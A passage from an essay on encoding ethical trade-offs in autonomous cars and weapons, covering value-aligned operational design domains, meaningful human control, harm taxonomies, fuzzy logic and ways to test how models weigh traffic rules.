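The most convincing defence of harm models is that they only have to be adequate approximations, and Elands and colleagues claim no more than that. McDowell was writing about a whole adult moral outlook, whereas a gun that defends a ship at close range needs acceptable answers only in the situations it will meet. The defence also does not require the gun to exercise moral judgement, because people did so before the mission. A critic can correctly answer that those people judged a class of situations and never saw the one that arose. How much this matters depends on how similar the situations in the class are.

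The uncodifiability thesis is therefore compatible with harm models for narrow tasks. It is a bigger problem when a person or system has to decide whether the model covers the present situation. A sensor can check whether another ship is within five kilometres, but deciding whether a crowd is fleeing or attacking may take the kind of judgement that McDowell thought could not be codified.

### Alternatives to a fixed formula

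One alternative is to define the boundary in terms of values. Engineers already specify an automated car's operational design domain, the conditions, such as roads and times, in which it can drive safely. Rakow and colleagues propose *value-aligned* operational design domains, which specify the goals the car may sacrifice on its own, how these rank, and the conditions for entering and leaving the domain. In their example, a car on a motorway may trade emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow against each other, and the driver has accepted up to 20% more travel time. The car asks the driver what to do if it predicts with 85% confidence that it will exceed this limit. It hands over control if it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds.

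This is a good way to keep a machine away from decisions it should not make, and it would work alongside a goal function. It still depends on value judgements. A car that estimates an 80% chance of exceeding the driver's limit carries on without asking because somebody set the threshold at 85%. The three goals have equal rank, so the car still needs a way to choose between them. Rakow and colleagues also leave open how often a machine may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest patterns such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A car could satisfy that pattern by driving economically only where this adds little time.

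Weapons can have similar boundaries. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises three policies from Amoroso and Tamburrini. Under *boxed autonomy*, a person confines the weapon to an operational box. Under *denied autonomy*, a person controls every critical event. Under *supervised autonomy*, people monitor the weapon constantly and intervene when necessary. Only boxed autonomy is of much use against a mass missile attack, because the other two policies need a person who can react in time.

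A second line of research concerns whether a system responds to human reasons. Calvert describes two conditions for meaningful human control that Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven introduced in 2018. *Tracing* requires at least one person who can exert control and bears moral responsibility for what the system does. *Tracking* requires the system to act in line with people's reasons and intentions. The relevant people include lawmakers, designers and other road users, as well as the driver or operator.

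The expert interviews about the cyclist show that a car that tracks "human reasons" has to track reasons that conflict. The researchers sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories, including safety, legality, efficiency and comfort. Several experts thought the car should cross the double yellow line, because staying behind the cyclist could frustrate other drivers and create new risks. Only one said explicitly that the car should stay behind, and that expert was also the only one with a background in law.

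*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025) handles the conflict by turning each person's reasons into a function and scoring the trajectories that an existing planner proposes. This is another weighted score, but the adjustable weights apply to people, and a balance function discourages leaving anyone out. In an invented example, trajectory A satisfies the passenger, the lawmaker and the cyclist to degrees of 1, 0 and 0.8, and trajectory B satisfies them to degrees of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. A has the higher average (0.60 against 0.57), but a balance function could favour B because A does not satisfy the lawmaker at all. Somebody would have to decide how strong that function should be.

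Typologies of harm address the problem of forgotten attributes more directly. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, list 66 kinds of harm in 11 categories. They also classify who or what can suffer harm, from living people to ecosystems and democratic norms, and consider how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible. They report that the list covers more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents, and they tried it on harms from 16 works of science fiction. They also checked whether removing any category would leave some harms impossible to express. This check shows that every category is needed, but not that the list is complete.

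A designer can use such a list as a checklist before choosing attributes, but it does not supply weights. Khan and Prithula rate how directly 11 ethical theories condemn each category of harm, on a scale up to 3. Bodily harm averages 2.91 and financial harm 1.91. These ratings do not measure how bad each harm is, and a designer who used the averages as weights would treat an injury as only about one and a half times as bad as a financial loss.

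MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* expanded an earlier list of ten harm categories to 13 by adding psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. It rates the severity of reported incidents in each category. MIT points out that rating single incidents misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers. A goal function that scores one action at a time misses these harms for the same reason.

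Language models could help people draw up more detailed lists. *Machine Understanding of Harms* (Jebari and Greenberg, 2026) starts from *thick harm verbs* such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which both describe how a harm happens and evaluate it. An analyst breaks each verb down into the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that a machine would have to detect. For "puncture", these might include a pointed object, a surface it can pierce and enough force. Language models assist with the analysis under the direction of human analysts.

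The method is promising for household or factory robots, where most harms are physical and have names. It would help less with harms that no verb describes, such as the slow loss of a neighbourhood's trust in its police. Reviewers are also likely to be better at spotting wrong features in a draft than missing ones, particularly if the model was trained on texts that omit the same harms. The verb alone also does not show whether an act is wrong, since a nurse who gives an injection punctures skin too. The method produces a better list of attributes for the world model to detect, but people still have to weigh them.

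Dyoub and Lisi try to represent the vagueness of ordinary words mathematically. They think nobody can completely eliminate gaps in the assessment of ethical risk, and they object that the basis for the weights in some earlier medical systems is unclear. They use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. A designer might say, for example, that a risk of 2% or less is not "high" at all, that a risk of 6% or more is fully "high", and that the degree rises linearly in between. A risk of 4% is then "high" to degree 0.5. Rules such as "if the risk is high and the patient is frail, alert a nurse" then take effect gradually, less abruptly than rules with thresholds do in other models. However, the designer has to justify two numbers, 2% and 6%, instead of one.

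Developers of general-purpose AI agents often state values in prose, because nobody can list the attributes for every task an agent may receive. In one sentence, they can tell an agent to make way for an ambulance even if this means breaking a minor traffic rule, and they can leave a standard such as "not unreasonably out of proportion" as open as it is in Dutch law. But there is still an exchange rate, which now depends on how the agent interprets the text, and a legislator cannot look it up or change it directly.

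Testers can still estimate how much weight an agent gives a rule from its decisions. *CARE-Drive* (2026) offers a framework for assessing whether vision language models, which process both images and text, respond systematically to explicitly stated human reasons when they make driving decisions. Suppose a tester varies only the delay behind the cyclist. If the model crosses the double yellow line to save ten minutes but not to save five, it treats the rule as worth between five and ten minutes of delay in that scene. The estimate may change with the wording or the picture, as people's ratings did when researchers replaced drawings with animations, so the tester would have to repeat the question in many forms. If an agent can do serious harm quickly, designers should also put a few hard limits in separate code that does not depend on how the model interprets its instructions.
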